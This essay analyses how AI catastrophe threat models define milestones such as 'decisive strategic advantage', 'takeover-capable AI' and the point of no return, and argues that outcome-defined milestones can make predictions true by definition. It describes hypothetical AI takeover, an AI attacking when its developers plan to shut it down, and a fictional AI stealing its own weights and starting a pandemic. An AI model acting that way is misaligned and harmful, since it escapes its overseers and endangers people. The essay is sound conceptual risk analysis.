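# Circular definitions in AI catastrophe threat models

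## AI threat models and the milestones they depend on

In research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a threat model describes the steps by which AI could lead to a given harm, usually a catastrophe such as human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares threat modelling to risk modelling at NASA. Engineers there look for serious failures that are plausible enough to be worth exploring or guarding against, without trying to prove that a space mission will fail.

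Much of the academic work concerns the power-seeking threat model, in which highly capable future AIs acquire power and use it to wipe out or disempower humanity. Bales explores a different model, in which disinformation, cyberattacks, easier access to weapons and growing inequality worsen one another until together they amount to a catastrophe.

Three terms appear in nearly all of this literature. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI pursues and the goals people want it to pursue. Takeover is when an AI or a group of AIs seizes control of the world. Disempowerment is humanity's loss of power, whether AIs seize it or people gradually hand it over.

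That last word can mean that AIs control people, that people can no longer live well, or that they have no say over where civilisation goes. The choice of meaning affects what counts as a catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, as a failure of humanity to survive. They do not count "mere loss of control", in which AIs hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. A government of AIs that left private life alone would therefore be a takeover but not, in their sense, an existential catastrophe.

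### Why threat models have prerequisites

Nearly every threat model has a prerequisite, a condition that must hold before the harm can happen. It is usually a level of AI ability, as in "once AI can do X, then ...". Threat models need prerequisites because the worry is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. In early 2025, Bales noted that most people doubted that the AI of the time could cause an existential catastrophe, and that the concern was typically about systems of the coming years or decades. Someone building a threat model can either argue that such systems will exist or assume that they will and work out what follows. Bales assumes it and calls the result a conditional threat model.

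Bales assumes that power stays spread among many governments and companies, that change comes slowly enough for people to keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent pursues an unbounded goal at any cost. Bales also assumes that AI rapidly becomes more sophisticated and spreads through the economy, the military and research. None of these assumptions includes a catastrophe. A reader can grant all of them and still doubt that the harms Bales describes would add up to one, so the argument still needs to show that they would.

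Takeover arguments tend to be structured differently. Kaj Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* catalogues separate routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. Sotala splits most arguments for AI risk into two claims. The capability claim is that an AI could become able to seriously damage human well-being. The values claim is that it might act on values at odds with humanity's and do that damage.

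Sotala illustrates the split with a fault tree by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, a diagram safety engineers use to trace an accident back to its causes. The catastrophe is at the top and requires both of the conditions below it: an AI develops into a superintelligence with a "decisive strategic advantage", and its actions are unsafe. Each condition depends on three others. The prerequisite of a decisive strategic advantage is in the capability half of the tree. It already describes the AI by its position relative to the rest of the world and does not list what the AI can do.

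### Milestones defined by their outcome

This kind of prerequisite is an outcome-defined milestone, meaning its definition includes the harm the threat model predicts. One example is "AI that could take over if it tried."

The best-known milestone is the "decisive strategic advantage" in Barrett and Baum's fault tree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The definition doesn't specify the advantages. They could be better weapons, faster research, more money or a gift for persuasion, as long as together they are enough for world domination.

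Whether a capability is sufficient also depends on the opposition. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An AI could therefore meet the threshold in one world while an identical AI in a better defended world does not.

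Sotala thought that requiring a decisive strategic advantage set the bar unnecessarily high. An AI could launch an attack meant to destroy civilisation, kill most of humanity and perish along with its victims. It would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, because it dominated nothing, but almost everyone would call the result a catastrophe. If safety research deals only with AIs that could dominate the world, much of it will also look irrelevant to anyone who finds domination far-fetched, and some defences might prevent domination without preventing mass death.

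So Sotala proposed a weaker milestone, the major strategic advantage. This is also a level of technological and other advantages, but it only has to be enough "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Sotala calls a risk catastrophic if it might do serious harm to people's well-being around the world and kill at least ten million of them.

The weaker threshold, a major strategic advantage, is broad. In a 2018 blog post about the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala says that a person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war. Taken literally, the definition implies that several people alive today have a major strategic advantage. Sotala intended the concept to be broad, so this isn't an objection to it, but it does mean that we can infer little about a system's intelligence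 from the fact that it has reached this milestone.

Other writers define milestones in the same way. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo dates takeover by the point of no return, when people concerned about the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a "dangerous" level of intelligence as one at which operating an unaligned system kills everybody on Earth. Some researchers speak of takeover-capable AI, roughly AI that would have a substantial chance of seizing the world if it tried.

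A capability-defined milestone, by contrast, specifies tasks that an AI can do, so an observer can check it without knowing whether the harm would follow. For example, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines "top-human-expert-dominating AI" as AI that beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task that a person could do remotely, while being at least twice as fast and within a factor of five on cost. This definition does not depend on whether such a system could take over the world.

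### Four kinds of outcome-defined milestone

Outcome-defined milestones are not all alike. They refer to the harm in different ways:

1. *The harm has happened.*
2. *The harm would happen if the AI tried to bring it about.*
3. *The harm would happen with at least a stated probability.*
4. *People can no longer prevent the harm.*

The practical difference between them is in what an observer has to know in order to say that the milestone has arrived.

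To identify a harm that has already happened, an observer needs a record of events. Kokotajlo describes the usual picture of takeover as AIs firmly in political control of the world, ordering people about and monopolising violence. An observer can check for this by looking at who gives the orders and who commands the armies. People may dispute borderline cases, but they would be disagreeing about the present. Such a milestone is useless as a warning because it is reached only once the harm has happened.

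Graded scales of harm can work in much the same way, though less cleanly. The mildest degree of lost control in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) is "deviation", which covers events whose damage stays below the US government's economic threshold for national-level events. An observer can apply that threshold by adding up losses. A graver degree, "bounded" loss of control, covers events that do great damage and are difficult but not impossible to contain. Observers can measure that damage too, but they have to predict whether the event can be contained, and they might reasonably disagree while it is happening.

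Whether an AI has a decisive strategic advantage depends on what *would* happen if it made a bid for power, which it may never do. Even historical cases, where the outcome is on record, are hard to classify. In Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's chapter (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas as an example, because a few hundred men had twice defeated empires of millions. Others objected that the Spaniards had captured or killed the opposing leaders, brought diseases to which they themselves were immune, and gained many more fighters from local rebellions. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI could also have help from human factions, so the Spaniards' local allies did not invalidate the example.

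Everyone in that exchange knew the Spaniards had won, but they disagreed about why. The definition depends on the reason, because if the Spaniards needed luck, their advantages were not sufficient, even though they won.

One participant in the same group also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in the first year after it built the atomic bomb, by striking Soviet cities while it alone had the weapon. Another answered that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would hardly have collapsed over a few cities. The second participant also noted that alternate history is not falsifiable. Historians still cannot settle the question, though they know the American arsenal of 1945 far better than anyone knows the abilities of a future AI.

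There is a further reason why "would succeed if it tried" may be the wrong place to draw the line. An AI might try without being likely to succeed. Sotala sets this out with a simple model by Carl Shulman. Let $P$ be the AI's own estimate of its chance of success, and let $EU$ stand for expected utility, that is, how good an outcome is by the AI's values. Aggression is then rational for the AI if

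$$P \times EU(\text{success}) + (1-P) \times EU(\text{failure}) > EU(\text{cooperation}).$$

If an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 90, it gains from aggression only when its chance of success is above 90%. If the value of cooperation falls to 20, perhaps because the AI's developers plan to shut it down, a chance just above 20% is enough. Rivalry has a similar effect. If two AIs could each dominate the world given enough preparation, each risks the other moving first while it waits, so either might act on slim odds. A failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people, and an observer who waits for an AI to have a decisive strategic advantage could miss that danger.

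A milestone defined by a probability can cover some of these cases. Under one definition, an AI is takeover-capable if it would be right to forecast a better than 25% chance of a successful takeover, supposing the AI tried and nobody else had powerful AI. The observer needs a defensible forecast of the attempt but doesn't have to know how it would end. However, two well-informed forecasters could agree on everything the system can do and still disagree about whether it qualifies, because one puts the chance at 10% and the other at 40%.

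Sotala's definition of "major strategic advantage" is almost of this kind. It specifies ten million deaths but no probability, only the word "might". Someone applying it has to decide how likely those deaths must be before an AI poses the risk.

Milestones about prevention shift attention from the AI to the people around it. One of Sotala's scenarios is a gradual takeover, in which companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AI systems. They know this is risky, but they continue because it is profitable and much else has come to depend on the systems. The AI never attempts a takeover in this scenario, so asking what would happen if it tried doesn't help an observer, who can instead ask when it became too late to prevent the outcome. Answering that requires knowing what voters, regulators and firms could still have undone at each stage and how difficult that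 would have been, which even complete test results for every AI involved would not show.

### What is left for the threat model to show

All four kinds include the harm, or the possibility of it, in the definition of the condition. How much this matters depends on the rest of the argument. Sotala reduces the standard case for concern about superintelligence to two steps: an AI could become superintelligent, and superintelligence would enable it to take over the world. Sotala then observes that people are interested in superintelligence because "by assumption" it has the cognitive capabilities that a takeover requires. If superintelligence is defined that way, the second step needs little evidence, but the first is much harder to establish than it looks.

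Much of the literature may rely on assumptions like this one. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, classic analyses of AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AIs can take over the world very easily and by many different paths. Without that assumption, an AI's choice whether to seek power involves much more complicated trade-offs.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set out two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean having the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. The second premise is still a substantive claim, because a system able to destroy humanity might have goals that keep it from doing so, or people might detect and disable it in time. But the first premise now amounts to a prediction that AI will be able to threaten human survival, so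 anyone checking it against the progress of real systems must first find out which abilities that takes. The three philosophers hold that their choice of terms makes no substantive difference to their arguments, and they invite readers to substitute their own. It is less clear whether the same is true of threat models in general, since a threat model whose condition already contains its conclusion may tell us little about the world.

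## Where a definition makes the prediction true by itself

For an AI to seize power, somebody has to build a sufficiently capable AI, the AI has to make a bid for power, and the bid has to succeed. The probability of a takeover by this route is a product of three terms:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = P(\text{built}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{built}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

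The vertical bar means "given that". For example, the success term is the chance that a bid for power works, given that somebody has built the AI and that it tries to take power.

"Built" is short for "somebody builds an AI that meets the milestone", so the wording of the milestone affects every term. If the milestone is a list of tasks, all three terms are open questions about the world. If the milestone is "AI that would take over if it tried", the success term is 1 by definition and no experiment could change it, because an AI that tried and failed would never have met the milestone.

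Under the outcome definition, doubts about whether the AI would win become doubts about whether anyone will build such an AI. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that someone builds AI better than human experts at nearly everything, a 30% chance that it then makes a bid for power, and a 40% chance that the bid succeeds. The probability of takeover is 7.2%. The outcome definition counts only AIs that would win if they tried, so the chance of building one is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. Multiplying that by the same 30% chance of a bid again gives 7.2%.

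| Milestone (illustrative numbers) | Built | Attempt | Success | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined by capabilities | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.072 |
| Defined by outcome | 0.24 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.072 |
| The two definitions mixed | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.18 |

The bottom row combines the 60% from the capability definition with the certainty of success from the outcome definition. Each number is correct under its own definition, but the result is 2.5 times too high. The error grows as the true chance of success falls. Mixing the definitions hardly changes the answer if that chance is 90%, but makes it twenty times too high if the chance is 5%.

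The table assumes that an AI that would win is exactly as likely to try as one that would lose. But Shulman's model of when aggression is worthwhile suggests that an AI that can judge its chances will attack more readily when they are good. Suppose AIs that would win try 60% of the time and AIs that would lose try 10% of the time. The overall rate of attempts is still 30% (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1), but the probability of takeover doubles to 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 14.4%. Both definitions still give the same answer if used carefully. Under the capability definition, the chance that an attempt succeeds rises to 80%. Under the outcome definition, the chance of an attempt rises to 60%. So anyone who switches definitions partway through has to re-estimate the chance of an attempt as well as the chance of success.

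### Three faults and a test

People who complain that a threat model is "true by definition" may have any of three faults in mind.

A tautology is a statement that is true by the meaning of its words. An example is "An AI that would take over if it tried would succeed if it tried." When an argument uses a tautology as a step, that step provides no evidence. This is harmless if the writer knows it and gives the evidence elsewhere, but it misleads readers if the writer presents the tautology as a discovery or a reason for confidence.

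The mistake in the bottom row of the table is equivocation, the use of one word in two senses so that an argument seems valid. The argument uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that outperforms experts in its evidence and AI that would win in its conclusion.

The remaining fault is reclassifying a system after the event. Imagine that an AI which had beaten human experts on every available test tried to seize control of a country and failed. Someone who had predicted that a superintelligence would win might answer that this was not a real superintelligence. Under an outcome definition this is correct, but it makes the test results weaker evidence that somebody has built a superintelligence. The next AI with the same results is less likely to qualify, so the "built" term has to come down. Someone who makes the excuse and leaves the 60% unchanged is protecting the prediction from the evidence.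 Optimists who say that only superintelligence is dangerous can do the same if a fairly ordinary system causes a disaster, by deciding that it must have been superintelligence.

Readers can help catch all three faults by asking whether someone could tell that a system meets the definition without first judging whether the harm would follow. The definition "beats the best human experts at virtually every remote task" passes this test, but "has a decisive strategic advantage" does not.

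A definition that fails this test isn't necessarily faulty. But the case for the prediction then has to be made by arguing that such an AI will be built, and any doubt about whether an AI could win becomes a doubt about whether one that fits the definition will be built. A definition that passes doesn't make the prediction true, because it leaves open the linking claim that an AI with the stated capabilities would be able to cause the harm, which is an empirical question.

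### Intelligence as prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. *Reason* magazine's review of the book, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, accuses them of a "linguistic sleight of hand" that puts this conclusion into the definition of intelligence.

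One definition of intelligence includes both predicting the world and steering it. Reason objects that understanding and acting are separate capacities. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute but can't clear the traffic. If intelligence includes steering, then any sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition. Reason argues that this turns the alignment problem from a hypothesis about how certain AI systems might behave into "a tautology about how all intelligent systems must behave".

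Yudkowsky and Soares defend the definition in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement. They define intelligence by the work it does, as a physicist might define an engine as anything that converts other forms of energy into motion. That definition of an engine covers a rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles, which have almost nothing else in common. They also argue that good prediction requires some steering. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. They say that "words are just words" and don't object to people using "intelligence" in another sense.

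The definition passes the test of independence because an observer can score both prediction and steering without having an opinion about human extinction. The observer compares the probabilities a system gave with what then happened, and checks whether the system gets where it is trying to go. Yudkowsky and Soares give two harmless examples of systems that do the work of intelligence within a narrow domain: the stock market, which predicts share prices better than almost anyone, and the chess program Stockfish, which steers chessboards towards checkmate better than any human.

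Reason's review also offers markets as a harmless example. According to the review, they both predict and steer, and they have generated "unprecedented prosperity, not existential catastrophe". This is a reasonable argument against the book, but it undermines the charge of tautology. If catastrophe followed from the definition, no benign market could fit it. The review also argues that some complex systems are impossible to predict efficiently, so even a superintelligence would struggle to steer a civilisation. This is an objection to the success term, and it would be pointless if the definition had already fixed success at 1.

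A weaker form of the circularity charge is fair. The definition settles whether an intelligent AI would act on the world, so anyone who accepts it has to ask instead whether companies will build AI that does. Reason said that language models only predict, and that the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans use traditional techniques that engineers can read and understand. That description is out of date, because companies now train the models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks. They are therefore trying to build systems that steer as well as predict.

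The definition also leaves open where an AI will steer. Two minds that predict well will tend to agree, because they check their predictions against the same reality, but they can still steer toward different outcomes, as two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter. They therefore need a separate argument that AIs will steer toward something lethal, and they spend most of the book trying to provide one.

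That attempt may fail. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) finds it unproven and treats whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity as a separate question, because "intelligence is not the same as power". These objections are about missing evidence, not circularity.

Other definitions of intelligence are much closer to definitions of power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point, and the essay's subtitle adds that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

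Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals can avoid this circularity if the measure covers many starting positions. Stalin achieved a great many goals from one position, with a state and an army to carry out orders. Measuring how well someone does from many positions, most of them without an army, would separate the person from the office, and Stalin would probably rank much lower. Similarly, a definition of AI capability already includes the takeover if "able to achieve its goals" means able to do so from inside a company's data centre while governments try to stop it, but not if it means doing well across a large range of unrelated tasks.

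### Smarter than any human, or smarter than humanity

"Superintelligence" has a similar problem. Kraus quotes two descriptions of it from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task, and one that is "smarter than humanity collectively". An AI could fit the first description and still lose to eight billion people who cooperate, share knowledge, control the power stations and have other AIs to help them.

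People on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded and that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, have argued over which of these "superintelligence" should mean. Some wanted to keep Bostrom's sense of an intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. They thought it was absurd to call an AI superintelligent because it was better than most people at some specific tasks, since a calculator would qualify. But one participant thought that an AI merely smarter than any human wasn't intrinsically that threatening, and that people could build one without everybody dying. This participant proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" for the kind of AI that people could not build safely without getting its goals almost exactly right.

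Another participant objected that whether an AI overwhelms people depends on their countermeasures as well as on its intelligence. The proposer replied that this was an advantage of the term, because we want to avoid an unfriendly AI that can overwhelm us, and we can do that either by not building AI of a given power or by making civilisation more robust. Later in the exchange, though, the proposer explained the term as intelligence so great that people would probably have to augment their own minds to compete. This second explanation is about the size of the gap in ability rather than who would win, so it passes the test of independence, at least in principle.

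A definition of superintelligence can compare it with humanity's combined ability and leave the harm out. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets the threshold above what large groups of top human experts could do together. An observer could test whether an AI meets this threshold, though with difficulty, by giving the AI and several research institutes the same problems. Someone could agree that an AI had reached this level and still doubt that it could take over the world.

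This creates a risk of equivocation. Forecasts that AI will soon outperform the best individual experts support a high value for "built". Claims that humanity would have no chance against AI are usually about AI that is smarter than everyone put together. Multiplying the values from these two sources gives the bottom row of the table.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this well by arguing that the weaker kind of AI may become the stronger kind. They expect companies to build AIs that automate AI research. In their book's three-chapter story, a superhuman AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic before it improves itself into a true superintelligence. This answer adds a step to the argument, and readers can doubt that step and give it a probability. The step is one possible source of the missing 0.4 in the illustrative numbers.

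But Sable has to get through the early part of the story without being smarter than humanity, so the confidence appropriate to a full superintelligence doesn't apply there. Kraus lists some ways people might stop it at that stage. Its developers could take more notice when it starts thinking in a language their interpretability tools can't decipher, AI companies could tighten their security so that it can't steal its own weights, and biology laboratories could tighten theirs. None of these is certain to work, but they show that the step from one kind of superintelligence to the other needs its own evidence.

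### General and instrumental intelligence

The most developed accusation of equivocation concerns whether an AI would make the attempt. Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) reconstructs the standard argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. The argument combines two premises. The "singularity claim" is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The "orthogonality thesis" is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

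Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but for different kinds of intelligence. An AI escapes human control because it has general intelligence, the broad kind people have, but more of it. Orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

They then try each meaning of "intelligence" in both places. If it means general intelligence throughout, it is no longer obvious that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a strange way to spend a life, and an intellect far greater than ours should be able to do the same.

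If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, programs that play Go already count as superhuman, but they are no danger to anyone because they know nothing about the world beyond the board. To be dangerous, a Go program would have to think about that world and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think of this couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to assume that an AI would have the first kind of thought but not the second.

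Müller and Cannon also consider two ways to rescue the argument. A defender could say that no goal is better than any other, so the AI has nothing to discover by reflecting. Or a defender could say that the AI might understand what is right but have no motivation to do it. They answer that defenders have neither openly stated nor justified the first assumption. The second would need its own defence, and anyone who adopted it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

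The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, but argues that its only standard for judging them is the goal it already has. An AI that wants to make paperclips, and wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead, will therefore ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will nearly always keep its goal.

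A paperclip-maximizing AI can consider the thought that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. But if "bad" means "fewer paperclips", it will reject the thought as false. Greater intelligence would make it less likely to accept the thought, because more intelligent agents are less likely to believe false things. On this view, our willingness to change goals may show only that we are confused about what we want. Häggström allows that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, leaves part of the question unsettled.

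The argument that an AI will keep its goals isn't true by definition, because it describes a mechanism that can also lead an AI to change them. Häggström gives an example in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker calculates that obeying will result in more paperclips, so it changes its goal.

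The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip-making AI couldn't come to see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI which switched goals for that reason would show that its goal had never been to maximise paperclips. Its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". This answer reclassifies the AI's original goal after the AI has changed it. If every AI that improves its goals counts as having had a different goal all along, no AI could ever be a counterexample to the claim that such goals are stable.

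This definition of "final goal" is consistent, but it changes the question to how many of the AIs that companies build will have goals that leave room for something worthier. Müller and Cannon could accept Häggström's definition and reply that most will have such goals. The two sides would then disagree about how training shapes AIs, which neither can settle by analysing the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon say that they may be wrong and that the standard argument may be sound.

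Another charge of equivocation concerns the strength of the orthogonality thesis. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, people defend the modest claim that a highly intelligent AI could in theory have almost any goal, then rely on a stronger one that makes hostile AI look likely. Whether this complaint is fair depends on the conclusion being drawn. The modest claim may be enough to conclude that AI poses some risk, but it can't supply a value for the attempt term, since in the illustrative numbers it rules out only 0 for that term.

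### Reinforcers and the law of effect

A similar argument took place on LessWrong over whether intelligence explains anything. In the discussion of *The Futility of Intelligence*, one commenter argued that the sentence "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" isn't empty, because it rules out that he won through overwhelming numbers, luck or better technology. *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’* answered that the concept is too vague to use for estimating how likely an AI is to have an advantage, or how large that advantage would be. It compared this use of "intelligence" to the way *Star Trek* writers put the word "tech" into a script wherever they needed to resolve the plot, and left consultants to fill in the details.

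Both have a point. The sentence about Lee does exclude some explanations, but it would be much more useful if people could judge a general's intelligence from some battles and use that judgment to predict the results of others. The psychologist Paul Meehl used essentially this argument in 1950 to defend a theory of learning.

Edward Thorndike's law of effect says, roughly, that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response when something satisfying follows it. Psychologists came to call the satisfying thing a reinforcer, and many defined it as a stimulus that strengthens the response before it. In 1947 Leo Postman warned that this was circular. If the only way to identify a reinforcer is to see whether the animal learns, then "the animal learned because of the reinforcer" seems to amount to "the animal learned because it learned".

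Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, distinguishes two meanings of "circular". A definition is circular if it uses the term it is supposed to define. The definition of reinforcement isn't circular in this sense, because an experimenter can measure the strength of a response without knowing anything about reinforcement. A proof is circular if it assumes its conclusion, and Meehl knew of no responsible theorist who had tried to prove the law that way. This left the worry that the law was empty, which Meehl answered by describing how someone could discover the law from scratch.

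A Martian who has never experienced a need or a pleasure watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it turns right nearly every time. Turning right brings it closer to a green wall, twists its body to the right, puts it in a knotty wooden box, and moves it nearer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus. It also brings the rat to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds affect which way the rat turns, and that their effect is much stronger when the rat hasn't eaten recently.

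So far the Martian knows one fact about one maze. The Martian then tries the seeds elsewhere and finds that they also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and marble-rolling. Other reinforcers turn out to be equally general. Meehl calls this generalisation the Weak Law of Effect: a stimulus that strengthens one response will strengthen any response the animal can learn. The law does not follow from the definition, and an experiment could show that it is false by identifying a stimulus that strengthens one response but not another that the animal is known to be able to learn.

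The Strong Law of Effect makes the bolder claim that all learning requires a reinforcer of this general sort. Meehl thought this claim was very much in doubt, which would make little sense if it were true by definition.

Meehl's account also suggests that reclassification is legitimate when it can be checked independently. A very hungry cat will probably never learn to carry a piece of fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, even for a food reward. Meehl explains this by a competing response, eating the liver, rather than protecting the law by declaring that food was not a real reinforcer that day. The competing response is so strong that the cat never gets as far as carrying the liver, and experimenters can check that explanation separately. Similarly, psychologists who suspect a hidden reward in some puzzling case of learning have to show that the proposed stimulus accompanied a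 known reward earlier in the animal's life. Someone who says that a failed AI "was not real superintelligence" should likewise have to name a missing ability that a test could have revealed before the attempt.

To use Meehl's method directly on takeover, we would identify takeover-capable AIs by seeing them take over in one setting and then check whether they could do it in others. Nobody will be able to run the later trials if the harm is permanent and worldwide. But developers can repeat smaller contests, in which an AI tries to break out of a secure computer, deceive the people overseeing it, or beat a team of experts in a wargame. They could then test whether an AI that beats human opposition in one kind of contest also beats it in the others, which is an equivalent of the Weak Law.

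This might well be false, since a brilliant hacker may be hopeless at persuasion. If it held across many contests, it would be evidence about contests that nobody had tried yet. However, pressing a lever and pulling a chain are tasks of about the same size for a rat, while beating everyone on Earth is a far larger task than beating a team of experts, so the last inference would still go from small contests to one much larger than any of the trials. Meehl's repair clearly needs an outcome that happens more than once.

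A later defence of the law of effect held that the law was never circular, even without transfer between situations, and that transfer is only one of several reasons for using the law in explanations. That seems logically right, because what the Martian learned from a single maze was already a fact about the world. But transfer made it possible to predict something new, which is what anyone assessing a future AI needs to do.

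### Fitness and survival

Critics have made a similar complaint of circularity about the phrase "survival of the fittest" in evolutionary biology. If the fittest organisms are defined as those that survive, the phrase means "the survival of those that survive" and explains nothing.

In the late 1970s Robert Brandon, and independently Susan Mills and John Beatty, proposed that fitness is a propensity, meaning a probabilistic tendency that an organism has because of its traits. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, an organism has a level of fitness before anyone knows how many offspring it will have. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before it can reproduce, the twins were still equally fit. Fitness can then help explain survival because it is no longer defined as survival.

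Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends a careful version of this account. It defines fitness as the probabilistic ability of organisms, based on their heritable physical traits, to survive and reproduce in a particular environment and population for a specified number of generations. Philosophers still disagree about some details, such as whether one generation is the right period to consider, but the account has a clear answer to the charge of circularity.

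It doesn't remove every tautology, because it is still true by definition that fitter organisms are more likely to survive and reproduce. Biologists have to find out empirically which traits make an organism fitter in a given place, and by how much. Similarly, in the outcome-defined row of the table, the 1 in the success column follows from the definition, so only the 0.24 needs evidence.

"Takeover-capable" makes sense as a propensity. An AI could have a 30% chance of seizing power if it tried, because of its abilities and the state of the world's defences, even if it never tries. So the milestone is meaningful even if a takeover hasn't happened or can happen only once. A definition with a 25% threshold guarantees only that the success term, the chance that an attempt would succeed, is above 0.25.

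An AI's ability to take over is harder to measure than a moth's fitness. Biologists can count the offspring of thousands of dark-winged and pale-winged moths. They can also study how a trait works, for instance by checking which moths are harder for birds to see against the local tree bark. Only the second method is available for AI, because there won't be thousands of takeovers to count. Someone has to describe what the AI can do without mentioning the takeover, describe the obstacles it would face, and work out how the attempt would probably go. This step from capabilities to outcome is the linking claim again, and it is the starting point of the case for stating threat models in terms of capabilities.

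Millstein's definition also specifies an environment, a population and a number of generations. A claim that some AI is takeover-capable likewise needs to specify what defences people have, which other AIs exist, and how long the attempt may take.

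## The case for a milestone defined by the loss of influence

Anyone deciding what to do about AI risk needs to know how long their work can still make a difference, and the date of a takeover is a poor guide to that. In 2020 Kokotajlo, who now heads the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, argued that forecasters should instead try to predict the point of no return, when people working on AI risk can no longer reduce it much.

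Suppose that AIs will take political control of the world in 2040, but that nobody will be able to stop this after 2033. Someone who starts a ten-year training program in 2026 will finish in 2036, which is before the takeover but three years too late to help prevent it. An accurate forecast of the takeover date would have encouraged this useless plan. Kokotajlo thought that other familiar milestones could mislead people in the same way, such as a doubling of the world economy in four years or the release of a superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's).

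Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who made the same point about existential risks in general. Ord gives the example of climate change, where people could pass the point of no return before the effects arrive. He recommends focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event. In a later edit, Kokotajlo added that a decision such as whether to go to graduate school should also allow for points of no return unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

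### How people could run out of options

Kokotajlo's post describes three situations in which AIs do not yet rule anything but it is already too late.

In one scenario, a developer has built a superhuman AGI and keeps it confined to a secure computer. Nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will soon have their own. The first developer can't convince the others of the danger in time, so they will release theirs. Only another unaligned AGI would be strong enough to oppose an unaligned AGI. The AIs might still need years to conquer the world, but nobody could change the result.

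In another scenario, no AI is superhuman. Many narrow systems spread through the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for making them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow progress or to keep AI out of positions of power. This is close to Sotala's gradual takeover, but Kokotajlo emphasises that people later wish they had built a political movement when the opposition was weaker.

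In the third scenario, AI is unimpressive at everything except persuasion. Persuasion tools have ruined what Kokotajlo calls "collective epistemology", a society's shared ability to work out what is true. Factions with more money and data have better tools and dominate the attention of AI companies and governments. Alternatively, the people who worry about AI split up or become worse at finding the truth. They remain free to act, but either nobody listens or they no longer know what would help.

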